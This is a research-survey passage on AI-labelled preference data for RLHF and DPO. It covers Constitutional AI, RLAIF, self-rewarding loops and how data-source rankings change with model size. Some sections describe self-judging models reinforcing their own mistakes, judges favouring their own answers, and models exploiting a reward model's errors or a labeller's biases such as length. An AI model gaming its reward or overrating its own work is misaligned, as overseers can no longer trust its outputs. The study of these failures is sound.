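Anthropic used labels of this kind in *Constitutional AI*. The company wrote 16 short principles about harm and drew one at random for each pair of answers. Under one principle, the labeller picks the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Varying the principle made the reward model more robust than using the same one every time.

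Before the preference training, Anthropic had an earlier model answer provocative prompts, criticise its answers in light of a principle and rewrite them, then fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 provocative prompts, and another model labelled them for harmlessness. Anthropic still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so AI labels replaced human labels only for harmlessness.

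Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When the labeller reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Anthropic fixed this by restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which by the formula above limits the target difference in scores to 0.41. Even with this fix, some models trained for too long added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative prompts.

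Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harmlessness labels. But the human labels were collected when crowdworkers were rewarding evasive answers, whereas Anthropic told the people evaluating the finished models to prefer answers that explained any objections. The models also started from different points, since only the constitutional ones had been trained on rewritten answers. The result is therefore good evidence for the whole method but weaker evidence for AI labels alone. AI labels do have a practical advantage, because a developer who changes a principle can relabel the data without hiring anyone.

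### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran the comparison that Anthropic hadn't. They had Google's PaLM 2 L label pairs that already had human labels, then trained one reward model on each set of labels. They used each reward model to train PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the family, with reinforcement learning, and people judged the results.

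| Task | SFT only | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts: preferred to SFT | | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation: preferred to SFT | | 64% | 63% |
| Provocative conversation: harmless answers | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness, so the two were effectively tied. Both wrote longer answers than the SFT model but still beat it after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

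The large advantage on harmlessness may be due as much to noise in the human labels as to the quality of PaLM 2's labels. The harmlessness pairs come from HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers often disagreed. With human labels that noisy, a consistent AI labeller can do better without being very good.

PaLM 2 L agreed with the human labels on 78.0% of the summary pairs, while people had agreed with each other on 73 to 77% of that dataset. The AI's higher figure may reflect easier pairs, since Lee and colleagues kept only those on which the annotator was highly confident. With the best prompts, the AI's agreement with human labels was 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness. Models trained on the AI labels were still as good as those trained on human labels, so a labeller can disagree with people on many individual pairs and still convey roughly the right preferences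 overall.

Combining human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone. Lee and colleagues think a different way of combining them might.

### How much the labeller's size matters

The same experiment gives the clearest evidence on labeller size. Lee and colleagues had three PaLM 2 models label the summary pairs, and trained PaLM 2 XS on the labels from the largest and the smallest.

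| Labeller | Agreement with people | Trained model preferred to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 71% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 68% |

Agreement fell by 15 points from the largest labeller to the smallest, but the trained model's win rate fell by only 3 points, which could be due to chance.

Noise that averages out would explain this. Random guessing would agree with people half the time, so PaLM 2 L's agreement is 28 points above chance and PaLM 2 XS's is 12.7. If the errors are independent, the number of labels needed to average them out grows with the inverse square of this margin, so the small labeller needs about $(28/12.7)^2 \approx 4.9$ times as many, which is affordable when labels are cheap. Some of the small labeller's mistakes also do little harm. The order of the answers swayed it more, and averaging over both orders turns that bias into labels near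 50%, from which a reward model learns almost nothing.

The labeller can even be the model being trained. In another experiment, PaLM 2 XS scored its own answers from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no separate reward model. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. For helpful conversation, the labeller was identical to the starting model, yet people preferred the trained model to the starting one 66% of the time.

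These are 2023 models, and Google never published their parameter counts, so we can't use the percentages to set a minimum size for a labeller today. Ability on the task is a better guide than size. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models from 3B to 72B judge pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Models that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging the answers, with correlations of 0.80 on mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 on coding. A small model may therefore be a good judge of advice about smoke alarms but useless on competition mathematics. Once several labellers can do the task, the choice among them may hardly matter, which would explain why Lambert and colleagues got almost the same results from five AI judges when building Tülu 3.

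Anthropic had similarly found that larger models more often picked the better answer in 438 comparisons its researchers wrote to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The trend suggested that models with more than 52B parameters would rival reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

### Models that judge their own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had a model judge its own answers over repeated rounds of training. Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale, with a point for each criterion it met, such as relevance or clarity. The team paired each prompt's answers with the highest and lowest average scores and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The trained model then wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

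| Training so far | Agreement with human rankings | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on example answers | 65.1% | |
| SFT on example answers and example judgements | 78.7% | 9.94% |
| One round of self-judged pairs | 80.4% | 15.38% |
| Two rounds | 81.7% | 20.44% |

The model became a better judge as it trained, without any new examples of judging. But the self-judged rounds added only 3 points of agreement, compared with almost 14 from the earlier training on 1,630 example judgements. Those examples relied on people, since Yuan and colleagues kept a judgement only if its scores matched a human ranking. The training also relied on other models. Llama 2-Chat wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model to decide when to stop training.

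The average answer also more than doubled in length, and these win rates aren't adjusted for that. Scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 60.3 to 57.7 over the two self-judged rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics. Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off eventually, and they didn't test safety.

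Smaller models may not judge answers well enough to label them, as *Just Say What You Want* (2024) points out. It skips the judge and labels each answer by the instructions that produced it. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment, Simplified*, do something similar with models that have had no alignment training. The model describes a helpful assistant and a harmful one, then answers the same question in each role. The helpful assistant's answer becomes the chosen one. No judge compares the answers, so the label is right only if the model played both roles properly. The team also discards pairs whose internal representations in the model are too similar.

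Adila and colleagues use these pairs to adjust the model's internal representations while it writes, without training on them. They find the main directions in which the representations of the two kinds of answer differ, then adjust along those directions. GPT-4 judged the adjusted model better than the original in 87.5% of the tests, with an average net gain of 7.2 percentage points. Two related methods that used human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF improved the model in 75% and 56.3% of the tests. However, the self-generated pairs had an advantage because the model wrote them for the task, while the HH-RLHF pairs are general conversations.

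### How a self-judging model can reinforce its mistakes

If a model wrongly believes that holding down the test button fixes a chirping alarm, it will probably give that advice a high score. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple loop in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. With $\beta = 1$ and the current model as the reference, the ideal result of each round is to square every answer's probability and rescale:

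$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^2$$

The loop makes a model give its most common answer more often, without adding any new information. In the earlier example, the model gave the test-button answer, which was wrong, 70% of the time and the short battery answer 28%. Three rounds would raise the wrong answer to 86%, then 97.5%, then 99.9%. If the battery answer had started at 70%, the same three rounds would have made the model almost always right.

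A judge that reads the answers can recognise a good one that it would rarely have written, so real loops needn't behave this badly. But Chen and colleagues found that judges often miss their own errors. When its own answer was wrong and another model's was right, Qwen2.5-72B, one of their strongest judges, still preferred its own 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but preferred a larger share of them to the correct alternative. When only one answer to a mathematics question was correct and the 72B model preferred its own, that answer was the correct one about 97% of the time.

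A model may also overrate its own answers without favouritism, because it may make the same mistake when checking a problem as when solving it. It would then also approve of another model's answer with the same error. Some judges underrate themselves. *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, where a negative figure means that a model rated its own answers lower than other judges did.

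In Yuan's loop, the model wrote both answers, so it couldn't favour its own over another model's. But its blind spots and preferences, perhaps including one for long answers, can build up over the rounds. Favouritism is a problem in pools that mix answers from several models, such as UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored some of its own answers. Through preference leakage, a judge also favours models trained on its output.

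Several things can slow the build-up. Chen and colleagues found that judges made this mistake less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits how far the model can move in each round, but resetting the reference every round, as in the squaring example, removes much of that protection. Checks from outside the loop are the most reliable remedy because they can contradict judgments the model makes with high confidence.

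### Sending the hard cases to people

People can provide an outside check on AI labels without reviewing every pair. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) have an AI model label all the pairs, then train a reward model on those labels. They rank the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the chosen answer than the rejected one. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If the reward model scores the rejected answer much higher, the method reverses the label automatically. People label the doubtful pairs ranked just above these, and the cycle repeats with a new reward model.

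On HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit summaries, this was as accurate as full human labelling and took 6 to 7% of the human work. Models trained with DPO on the corrected data beat models trained on the human-labelled data, possibly because some of the human labels were wrong.

The method looks for labels that break the labeller's own pattern, so it can miss a consistent bias. If the AI always prefers longer answers, the reward model learns the same preference, and the affected pairs look like the most reliable in the set. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the trusted pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. That check would catch a labeller whose criteria were badly wrong but could easily miss a mild bias.

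Other methods use a few human labels to help label many pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) finds human-labelled pairs that resemble the new one and shows them to a group of AI labellers, which then vote on the new pair. Lee and colleagues found that eight fixed examples lowered PaLM 2's agreement with people on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%, so it may be important to choose examples that suit each pair. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activity with about 500 human labels, compared with 50,000 for its baseline, and uses the classifier to label the remaining pairs. In a small blind test, people preferred the resulting model to the baseline when both were trained with IPO, a relative of DPO. They preferred the baseline when both were trained with DPO, which the paper attributes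 to DPO's sensitivity to wrong labels. Four annotators judged 250 pairs of answers spread over six comparisons, so the individual results are uncertain.

Some evidence that seems to favour AI labels over human ones actually compares two AI labellers. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled, and picked the 1% of pairs where those labels agreed least with the answers' similarity to one written by GPT-4o. Relabelling those pairs by similarity gave better models on six of eight measures, mostly by small margins. In one example, a question asked only for a singer's name. GPT-4 had scored the correct reply, "LaVern Baker", at 2.75 and a reply naming Cher at 3.25. Comparing answers with a good reference can evidently catch mistakes that a general judge makes, at least on questions with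 a single right answer.

Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, come closer to replacing people in safety training. They removed the safety training from four chat models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. An automated system then wrote attacks aimed at each model's current weaknesses, the model answered them, and two larger models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The comparison models learned from about 70,000 human-supervised pairs from Peking University, 6 to 11 times as much data as the automatically supervised models used. On harmful prompts, the automatically supervised models scored 17.1% better on safety than the comparison models and 6.75% worse on helpfulness. Human annotators also rated them 7.9% safer.

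This result shows that a safety programme without new human labels can work for small models. It doesn't show that the AI labels were better, because the prompts and answers also differed. The automatically supervised models learned from their own answers to attacks designed for them, which could have given them the advantage whether humans or an AI did the labelling.

Expert judgement is a harder standard for AI labels to meet. Lee and colleagues at Google argue that in fields such as medicine and law, the gold standard should be human experts trained to follow strict labelling policies. Their finding that AI and human labels performed equally well came from Reddit summaries and ordinary conversation, so it doesn't show whether AI labels can replace those of experts. Agreement with experts wouldn't be enough to settle the question either, because the clinicians in Elhassan's study agreed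 only moderately with each other about harm.

### What a larger number of labels buys

The strongest argument for AI labels is that a developer can afford many more of them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much the extra labels are worth. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget, meaning the largest average divergence from the starting model that the developer allows. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, and $p$ the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. If quality follows a bell curve, the average gain over the starting model is at most

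$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The formula comes from a selection problem. The best of $N$ random draws from a bell curve lies at most about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, so each further improvement takes many more draws. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the labels give no information about any others. The KL budget also limits selection, because picking the best of $N$ answers uses roughly $\log N$ of it. The lower of the two limits determines the result. With $K = 5$ and 10,000 comparisons ($\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$), more labels would add nothing if most answers are relevant. With a much larger $K$, the model would start to exploit the reward model's errors.

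Aouad and colleagues tested the law by training reward models of 0.6B to 4B on labels from a 70B reward model. They raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. It still fitted well when random errors reversed a third of the labels, although a curve based on plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well.

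When the amount of data limits the gain, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons increases it by about 12% ($\sqrt{11.5/9.2} = 1.12$). The exact figure depends on $p$, and is about 22% if only 1% of answers are relevant to a given prompt. A developer who cuts the price per label by nine tenths and spends the savings on more labels therefore gets a modest return, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

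The law also allows for random errors but not for a consistent bias, which is the main worry about AI labellers. The experiments couldn't have revealed such a bias, because the 70B reward model that supplied the labels also measured the final quality. If that model had overrated long answers, the small reward models would have learned to pick them, and the measured gains would have looked just as good.

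## Whether the ranking holds as the trained model grows

Adding labels brings small, fairly predictable gains, but the effect of enlarging the trained model is harder to predict. This is because a larger model gives better answers itself, has fewer stronger models to learn from, and may learn something different from the same preference pairs.

Nearly all the rankings of sources come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the evidence above that size is fragmentary. Within that range, a model's own answers stay ahead on safety in the one model family tested at several sizes, but that experiment used imitation instead of preference pairs. A model's existing abilities seem to affect the ranking more than its parameter count does.

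### What counts as persistence

A ranking holds strictly if the sources keep the same order at every model size. A developer choosing one dataset needs only a weaker condition, that the same source ranks first at every size.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. Let $S$ be the number of sources and $d_s$ the difference between source $s$'s ranks at two sizes. Then, if no sources tie,

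$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_s d_s^2}{S(S^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and 0 on average for unrelated orders. A high $\rho$ can hide a change of winner, because swapping the top two of seven sources still leaves it at 0.96. With three sources, even a $\rho$ of 1 could be due to chance, since two random orders match perfectly one time in six.

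The size of the gaps between sources also matters. If two sources gave attack success rates of 10% and 25% at 8B but 1% and 2% at 70B, their order would hold, but the choice between them would make little difference. If every source made the larger model less safe than it was before training, it would be best to use none of them, however they ranked.

Changes in gaps are also noisy. With 100 test prompts per model, the gap between rates of 15% and 25% has a standard error of about 5.6 points if the results are independent. The change in that gap between two model sizes has a standard error of about 8 points, as large as the average lead that self-generated data had over the all-model pool in the main safety experiment.

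### The baseline at 7 and 8 billion parameters

In that experiment, Wang and colleagues compared seven datasets on six models of nearly the same size, so the results show how much a ranking can vary for reasons other than size. Across the 15 pairs of models, the rank correlation of the attack success rates averages 0.86 and ranges from 0.74 to 0.99.

Most of this agreement comes from the two ends of the ranking. Training on a model's own answers gave the safest results for all six models, and the three direct-pairing datasets were always the worst three. The middle of the ranking is far less consistent. The all-model pool beat the human-labelled pairs on three models, lost on two and tied on one. If you rank only the two pools and the human-labelled pairs, and leave out the model with the tie, the average correlation drops to −0.1.

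Two results are worth testing in larger models: the lead of the model's own answers and the failure of direct pairing. A ranking that changes from one 7B model to the next can't be expected to hold at 70B.

The models also differed greatly in how safe they became. After training on their own answers, Mistral-7B v0.1 had an attack success rate of 1%, while Qwen-2.5-7B had a rate of 29%. Someone comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another could easily mistake this kind of difference for an effect of size.

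### Several sizes of one family

The obvious experiment is to train several sizes of one model family on self-generated, human-labelled and external preference pairs. A literature search found no such study, though one may exist.

ThinkSafe comes closest to testing whether the ranking holds as the trained model grows. It trained Qwen3 models of four sizes separately on their own filtered refusals and on two datasets from larger models, SafeChain and STAR-1. At all four sizes, self-generated data ranked first, STAR-1 second and SafeChain third. If the order at each size were random, there would be a 1 in 216 chance of all four matching. The table gives the differences in the combined rate of harmful answers and needless refusals, in percentage points.

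| Trained model | Lead of own answers over STAR-1 | Lead of own answers over SafeChain | Change after training on SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.2 | 15.6 | −2.9 (better) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.2 | 20.2 | +2.3 (worse) |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.3 | 26.5 | +9.0 (worse) |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.9 | 24.9 | +9.8 (worse) |

The lead over STAR-1 shows no trend with model size. The lead over SafeChain grows, mainly because SafeChain goes from slightly helpful to clearly harmful as the models get larger. The larger models were safer to begin with, so a mediocre dataset could reduce their safety more.

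This is good evidence that a model's own answers keep their lead from 0.6B to 8B, but it concerns SFT, and neither external dataset was human-labelled. The exception among the other models tested was an 8B DeepSeek model, on which STAR-1 gave the best results. DeepSeek built that model on Llama and its 1.5B and 7B relatives on Qwen, so the different result may be due more to the model family than to the extra billion parameters.

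The comparisons within a single model family that use actual preference pairs cover only external sources. Curci and colleagues trained six models of 1.5B to 8B, including the 4B and 7B chat versions of Qwen1.5, separately on two datasets with the same prompts. The first contained answers from many models, judged by an AI. The second always preferred Qwen3-4B's answer to Qwen3-0.6B's. The first dataset improved the average score of all six models. The second made three of them worse and helped the other three much less, so the first gave better results at both Qwen1.5 sizes.

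Geng and colleagues had found that a fixed pair of generators could match a judged pool on an 8B model. Model size doesn't explain why Curci's result differs, because that experiment included one 8B model and two 7B models.

Tülu 3 extends this kind of comparison to a much larger model. Its preference mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and by more at 70B, with both models built on Llama 3.1. However, Ai2 assembled somewhat different final mixtures for the two sizes. The result suggests that newer and stronger generators remain useful at 70B. But the Tülu 3 mixtures and UltraFeedback both consist mostly of answers from outside models, so the result doesn't show how those answers compare with the 70B model's own.

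### Capability matters more than parameter count

Sun and colleagues compared models' own answers with UltraFeedback's answers on five models. The models' own answers won on an 8B model and lost on a 2.7B one, but the results for the other three make it hard to attribute this difference to size.

The table sorts all five by how often the preference model favoured the trained model's own answers over the external ones before training. (The paper's formula swaps the two counts, but its text makes the meaning clear.) The gains are in points on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round of DPO.

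| Trained model | Own answers preferred | Gain from own answers | Gain from external answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | +9.45 | +3.14 |
| Zephyr-7B, after SFT only | 40% | +5.58 | +12.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | −0.56 | +1.83 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 23% | −1.60 | +0.16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 22% | −0.79 | −0.53 |

Self-generated answers did worse relative to external ones for Pythia-6.9B than for Qwen2.5-1.5B, even though Pythia is more than four times as large. Pythia is also an older model and had a much lower starting score. After a first round of training on external answers, both models gained more from a second round on external answers than from one on their own.

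Zephyr's ranking changed substantially with no change in model size. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's pairs but less varied. For the fresh Zephyr model, the order was UltraFeedback (+12.65), its own answers (+5.58) and Llama's answers (+5.41). After one round on UltraFeedback, the order was its own answers (+12.51), Llama's answers (+8.55) and UltraFeedback (+3.00). The rank correlation between these two orders is −0.5. That one round of training changed the order more than any difference between the six models in the safety baseline did.

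The same pattern holds when the external generator is much stronger. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports results for preference pairs generated by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with a reward model picking the best and worst answers. These pairs worked clearly better than the model's own for a Mistral-7B model that had been through SFT only. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which their developers had already tuned much further, the models' own answers worked better, even though the external ones came from a model eight or nine times as large.

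Huang and Goyal found that external answers worked better for a 1B Llama model, while a 7B one did better with its own answers. This difference could be another effect of this kind, since the two models belong to different generations of Llama. The better source can also vary by task, even when model size and training stage stay the same. Li and Khashabi found that a model's own answers worked better for mathematics and external ones for creative writing.

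For the smallest models, there may be no ranking. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, neither self-generated nor external preference pairs made a 1B model safer.

If the ranking depends on capability, self-generated data should move up in it as models grow, up to a point, because larger models in a family usually write better answers. But a developer would do better to compare the answers directly than to rely on parameter count, because a heavily trained 3B model could be ready to learn from its own answers while a raw 30B model isn't.

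### Larger models tolerate staler answers

One argument for self-generated data is that it can be fresh, but that advantage seems to shrink as models grow. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using online DPO with a reward model as the labeller.

To control staleness, they had the model write enough summaries for $N$ updates before it trained on any of them. With $N = 1$, every update used summaries from the current model. With $N = 64$, the model wrote new summaries only four times in 256 updates, so the last update in each round used summaries written 63 updates earlier.

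The researchers used a 6.7B reward model in place of human judges to measure how often the summaries beat human-written ones. They plotted this win rate against how far each model had drifted from its starting point. At 410M, the runs with $N = 16$ and $N = 32$ ended well short of the best result, but at 2.8B even the run with $N = 64$ came close to it.

Enlarging only the reward model, with the trained model kept at 410M, didn't add this tolerance. It let the trained model reach the same win rate with less drift, but the stalest run still did best with the smallest reward model. So the added tolerance came from enlarging the trained model.

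These are all a model's own answers, old or new. Stale answers still share most of the model's style and habits, which another model's answers may not, so Noukhovitch and colleagues give no reason to think that larger models handle external data better. Their finding applies to the narrower choice between one large batch of a model's own answers and many fresh batches. For a 2.8B model on this task, repeated sampling mattered less than Tajwar and colleagues' work on small models would suggest.

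Online DPO's tolerance of stale data may not carry over to other methods or much larger models. At 410M parameters, two ordinary reinforcement learning methods lost far more from stale data than online DPO did. A Llama 3.1 8B chatbot trained on stale answers matched one trained with full synchronization, but those answers were only one update old.

### The value of a pair depends on the model

A dataset's rank could also change because individual pairs are worth different amounts to different models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measure this with an influence function. For a preference pair $d$, a simplified version is

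$$\mathrm{IF}(d) \approx \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; d)$$

Here $\ell(\theta; d)$ is the DPO loss on the pair, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the average loss on a separate set of pairs, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest. A large positive value means a step that reduces the loss on this pair also reduces the average loss on the separate set. A negative value means learning from this pair makes the model worse at ranking the pairs in that set. Both gradients depend on the model's current parameters $\theta$, so the same pair can help one model and harm another.

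Pairs with medium influence were the most useful. Those with low influence were often noisy or ambiguous, and those with high influence led the models to overfit. Computing exact influence values for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a 1B model, so the team built an approximation that takes less compute and needs no gradients, and used it to choose training pairs separately for each model.

The choices overlapped more between Pythia models of different sizes than between models from different families. This suggests that scaling up within a family changes a preference pair's value less than switching families does, which is slight evidence that the ranking holds as models grow.

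The same work includes a small test of whether the ranking holds as the model grows, using five selections from UltraFeedback and three sizes of Pythia. The figures are win rates on UltraFeedback prompts against the same model before DPO.

| Pairs used | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.3% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| Random subset | 76.0% | 67.4% | 68.3% |
| Filtered by GPT-4 score | 76.8% | 70.8% | 72.0% |
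| Filtered by a reward model | 81.5% | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| Chosen for the trained model | 86.1% | 78.5% | 79.6% |

The order is identical at 410M and 1.4B. At 2.8B only the full set and the random subset swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. The gaps are also fairly steady, with the last row leading the full set by 10.9 points at 410M, 12.6 at 1.4B and 9.1 at 2.8B. But all five selections draw on one external dataset, and the last one contains different pairs for each model, so its lead shows only that the selection method worked at all three sizes.

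Results differed more sharply between two models of equal size. On Vicuna-Bench, a small set of chat questions, filtering by GPT-4 score raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 73.8% to 80.3% and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 62.1% to 52.2%. The test is too short for either change to be strong evidence alone, and Qwen3-8B's results on other tests hardly changed. Still, Zhang and colleagues are probably right that no filter can be best for every model if it doesn't depend on the model being trained.

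### A "preference ceiling" found in the smallest model

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) appear to answer the question of scale directly in *OOD-MMSafe*. They argue that training on fixed preference data improves safety less and less as models advance, and eventually does harm. They call this limit a preference ceiling.

Their models accept images as well as text. The benchmark has 455 innocent-sounding questions, each paired with an image that reveals a danger in answering carelessly. A model fails if it doesn't notice the risk. The researchers trained the models with DPO on BeaverTails-V, an image-based counterpart to BeaverTails, and on SPA-VL, another safety dataset. The table shows failure rates, so lower is better.

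| Preference data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 67.5% |
| SPA-VL | 84.4% | 69.0% |
| BeaverTails-V | 70.5% | 78.7% |

Qwen3-VL-4B, which got worse on both datasets, is the smaller of the two models, so "scale" can't mean parameter count here. It is also newer and more capable, and Wen and colleagues explain the result by capability. A third model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, was initially the weakest and gained the most from BeaverTails-V, where its failure rate fell by 14.1 points.

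The paper's text gives the newer model's loss with BeaverTails-V as 1.5 points, but its full results list that figure under SPA-VL and show a loss of 11.2 points for BeaverTails-V. The larger figure would make the supposed ceiling look more serious. However, SPA-VL also slightly harmed the older model, which doesn't fit an explanation based on rising capability.

The two datasets swap ranks between the models on this benchmark. BeaverTails-V ranked ahead on both models in two other safety tests, but a dataset can keep its rank and still stop being worth using. On those tests, it made the older model safer and the newer one less safe. On SIUO, one of the two, the older model's share of safe answers rose from 34.3% to 58.4%, while the newer model's fell from 68.9% to 56.3%.

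Wen and colleagues think the newer model's reasoning had advanced beyond the answers in the datasets. In that model, punctuation made up 56.1% of the tokens whose probabilities DPO had changed most, so training seems to have affected the format of its answers more than their content. Adding written safety rules to the model's instructions, without any training, cut its failure rate from 67.5% to 16.7%, so it was capable of better answers.

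This supports self-generated data in one respect, because a model's own answers improve with the model while the quality of fixed external answers stays the same. But the experiment involved only three models and no self-generated preference pairs, so the ceiling is a plausible hypothesis about old datasets that hasn't yet been established for large models in general.

### Evidence from larger models

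Anthropic's early work is still the most thorough on how preference training changes with model size. Askell and colleagues found that learning from ranked comparisons often improved faster with size than imitation did. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF harmed general abilities only in their smaller models.

These studies didn't compare sources, and in HH-RLHF the data shifted from external towards self-generated as the trained model grew. 52B models wrote nearly all its answers, so the reward model had learned from a much stronger model's text when the trained model was small, but from text much like the trained model's own when that model had 52B parameters. The results can't separate the effect of this shift from the effect of size.

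In the more recent Olmo 3, the 7B Instruct model scored 89.5 on Ai2's safety tests before DPO and 89.9 after it, while the 32B model fell from 92.1 to 88.9. There are several reasons to be cautious about concluding from this drop that preference pairs reduce safety at 32B.

The preference pairs may have differed between model sizes. For the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues filtered the SFT data further before training the 32B version and tuned the number of DPO pairs. The Instruct data could have differed in similar ways. The 32B model also started from a higher score. Since each size has only one before-and-after comparison, we can't tell from these figures whether another source of preference data would have done better.

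As with safety, DPO's effect on programming differed between model sizes. It lowered the 7B Instruct model's LiveCodeBench score by 1.2 points and raised the 32B model's by 14.2. But preference training slightly lowered both Think models' scores on two tests of following precise instructions.

In the recipe for Think, the chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B, which is no larger than the bigger of the two trained models. Using external data from a model no larger than the trained one becomes normal as trained models grow, and at the frontier there is no larger model to use.

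According to Meta's 2024 technical report on Llama 3, the 8B and 70B models improved greatly at coding when trained on a larger model's output. In early experiments, training the 405B model on its own output didn't help and could make it worse. Meta then ran and tested the generated code so that the model could learn from its mistakes.

The 405B result is weak evidence about how self-generated data performs at large sizes, because it concerns imitation. A model that imitates its own unselected answers gets no information about which are good. Something similar happened at 8B, where Geng and colleagues' model got worse by imitating its own answers but improved when they were the chosen answers in preference pairs. The 405B result is better evidence that a model's own answers need an outside check, from a labeller or a program test.

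### Reasons to expect the ranking to change

The simplest argument for training large models on their own answers is that a model learns less from outside answers once it is more capable than their source, while its own samples include more good answers for a labeller to find.

But a model can also become too good to learn from itself on a given set of prompts. A useful pair needs a good answer and a bad one. If each sample is good with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ samples contain both kinds with probability

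$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a model writes a good answer with probability $p$, the chance that five samples include both a good and a bad answer is 5% when $p$ is 0.01, 67% when $p$ is 0.2, 94% when $p$ is 0.5, and 5% when $p$ is 0.99. A small model rarely writes a good answer about the smoke alarm, and a large one rarely writes a bad one, so self-generated data should work best for mid-sized models. A developer can make a large model more likely to produce both kinds of answer by writing harder prompts or taking more samples, though this takes more work or compute. With 200 samples, the chance at $p = 0.99$ rises to 87%.

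This matters particularly for safety. If a large model already refuses 99% of plain harmful requests, most pairs built from those requests will contain two refusals, and training on such pairs made Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse less. The large model's remaining weaknesses will be in jailbreaks and unusual cases, so the choice of prompts could come to matter more than the choice of generator. Weaker outside models could also supply the bad answers cheaply, as they did for Olmo 3. But a gap in quality between the two answers doesn't guarantee improvement, since training on some pairs whose chosen answers came from a 72B model made Tülu worse.

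Larger models may also be better at finding shortcuts. They might more readily learn one stylistic cue for mathematics and the opposite cue for coding, which takes more capacity than learning a single general rule. Mixing many generators helps only with features unrelated to quality, so if stronger models tend to write longer answers, the mixed data will still reward length.

The evidence is mixed. SafeChain harmed the larger Qwen3 models more than the smaller ones, which fits the worry, but the larger models' higher starting scores would also explain it. In Li and colleagues' test, however, preference leakage was strongest in the smallest student model, and in Anthropic's work, larger reward models handled mixtures of helpfulness and safety labels better. Small models may rely on style because they can't learn much else from the data.

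If larger models do exploit cues more, direct pairing should stay at the bottom of the safety ranking, and the gap between it and training on the model's own answers should widen. Self-generated pairs would also be vulnerable, because a more capable model could become better at satisfying a labeller that hasn't improved. A labeller can be smaller than the model it trains when it knows the task well, but its consistent biases would then do more harm as the trained model grows.
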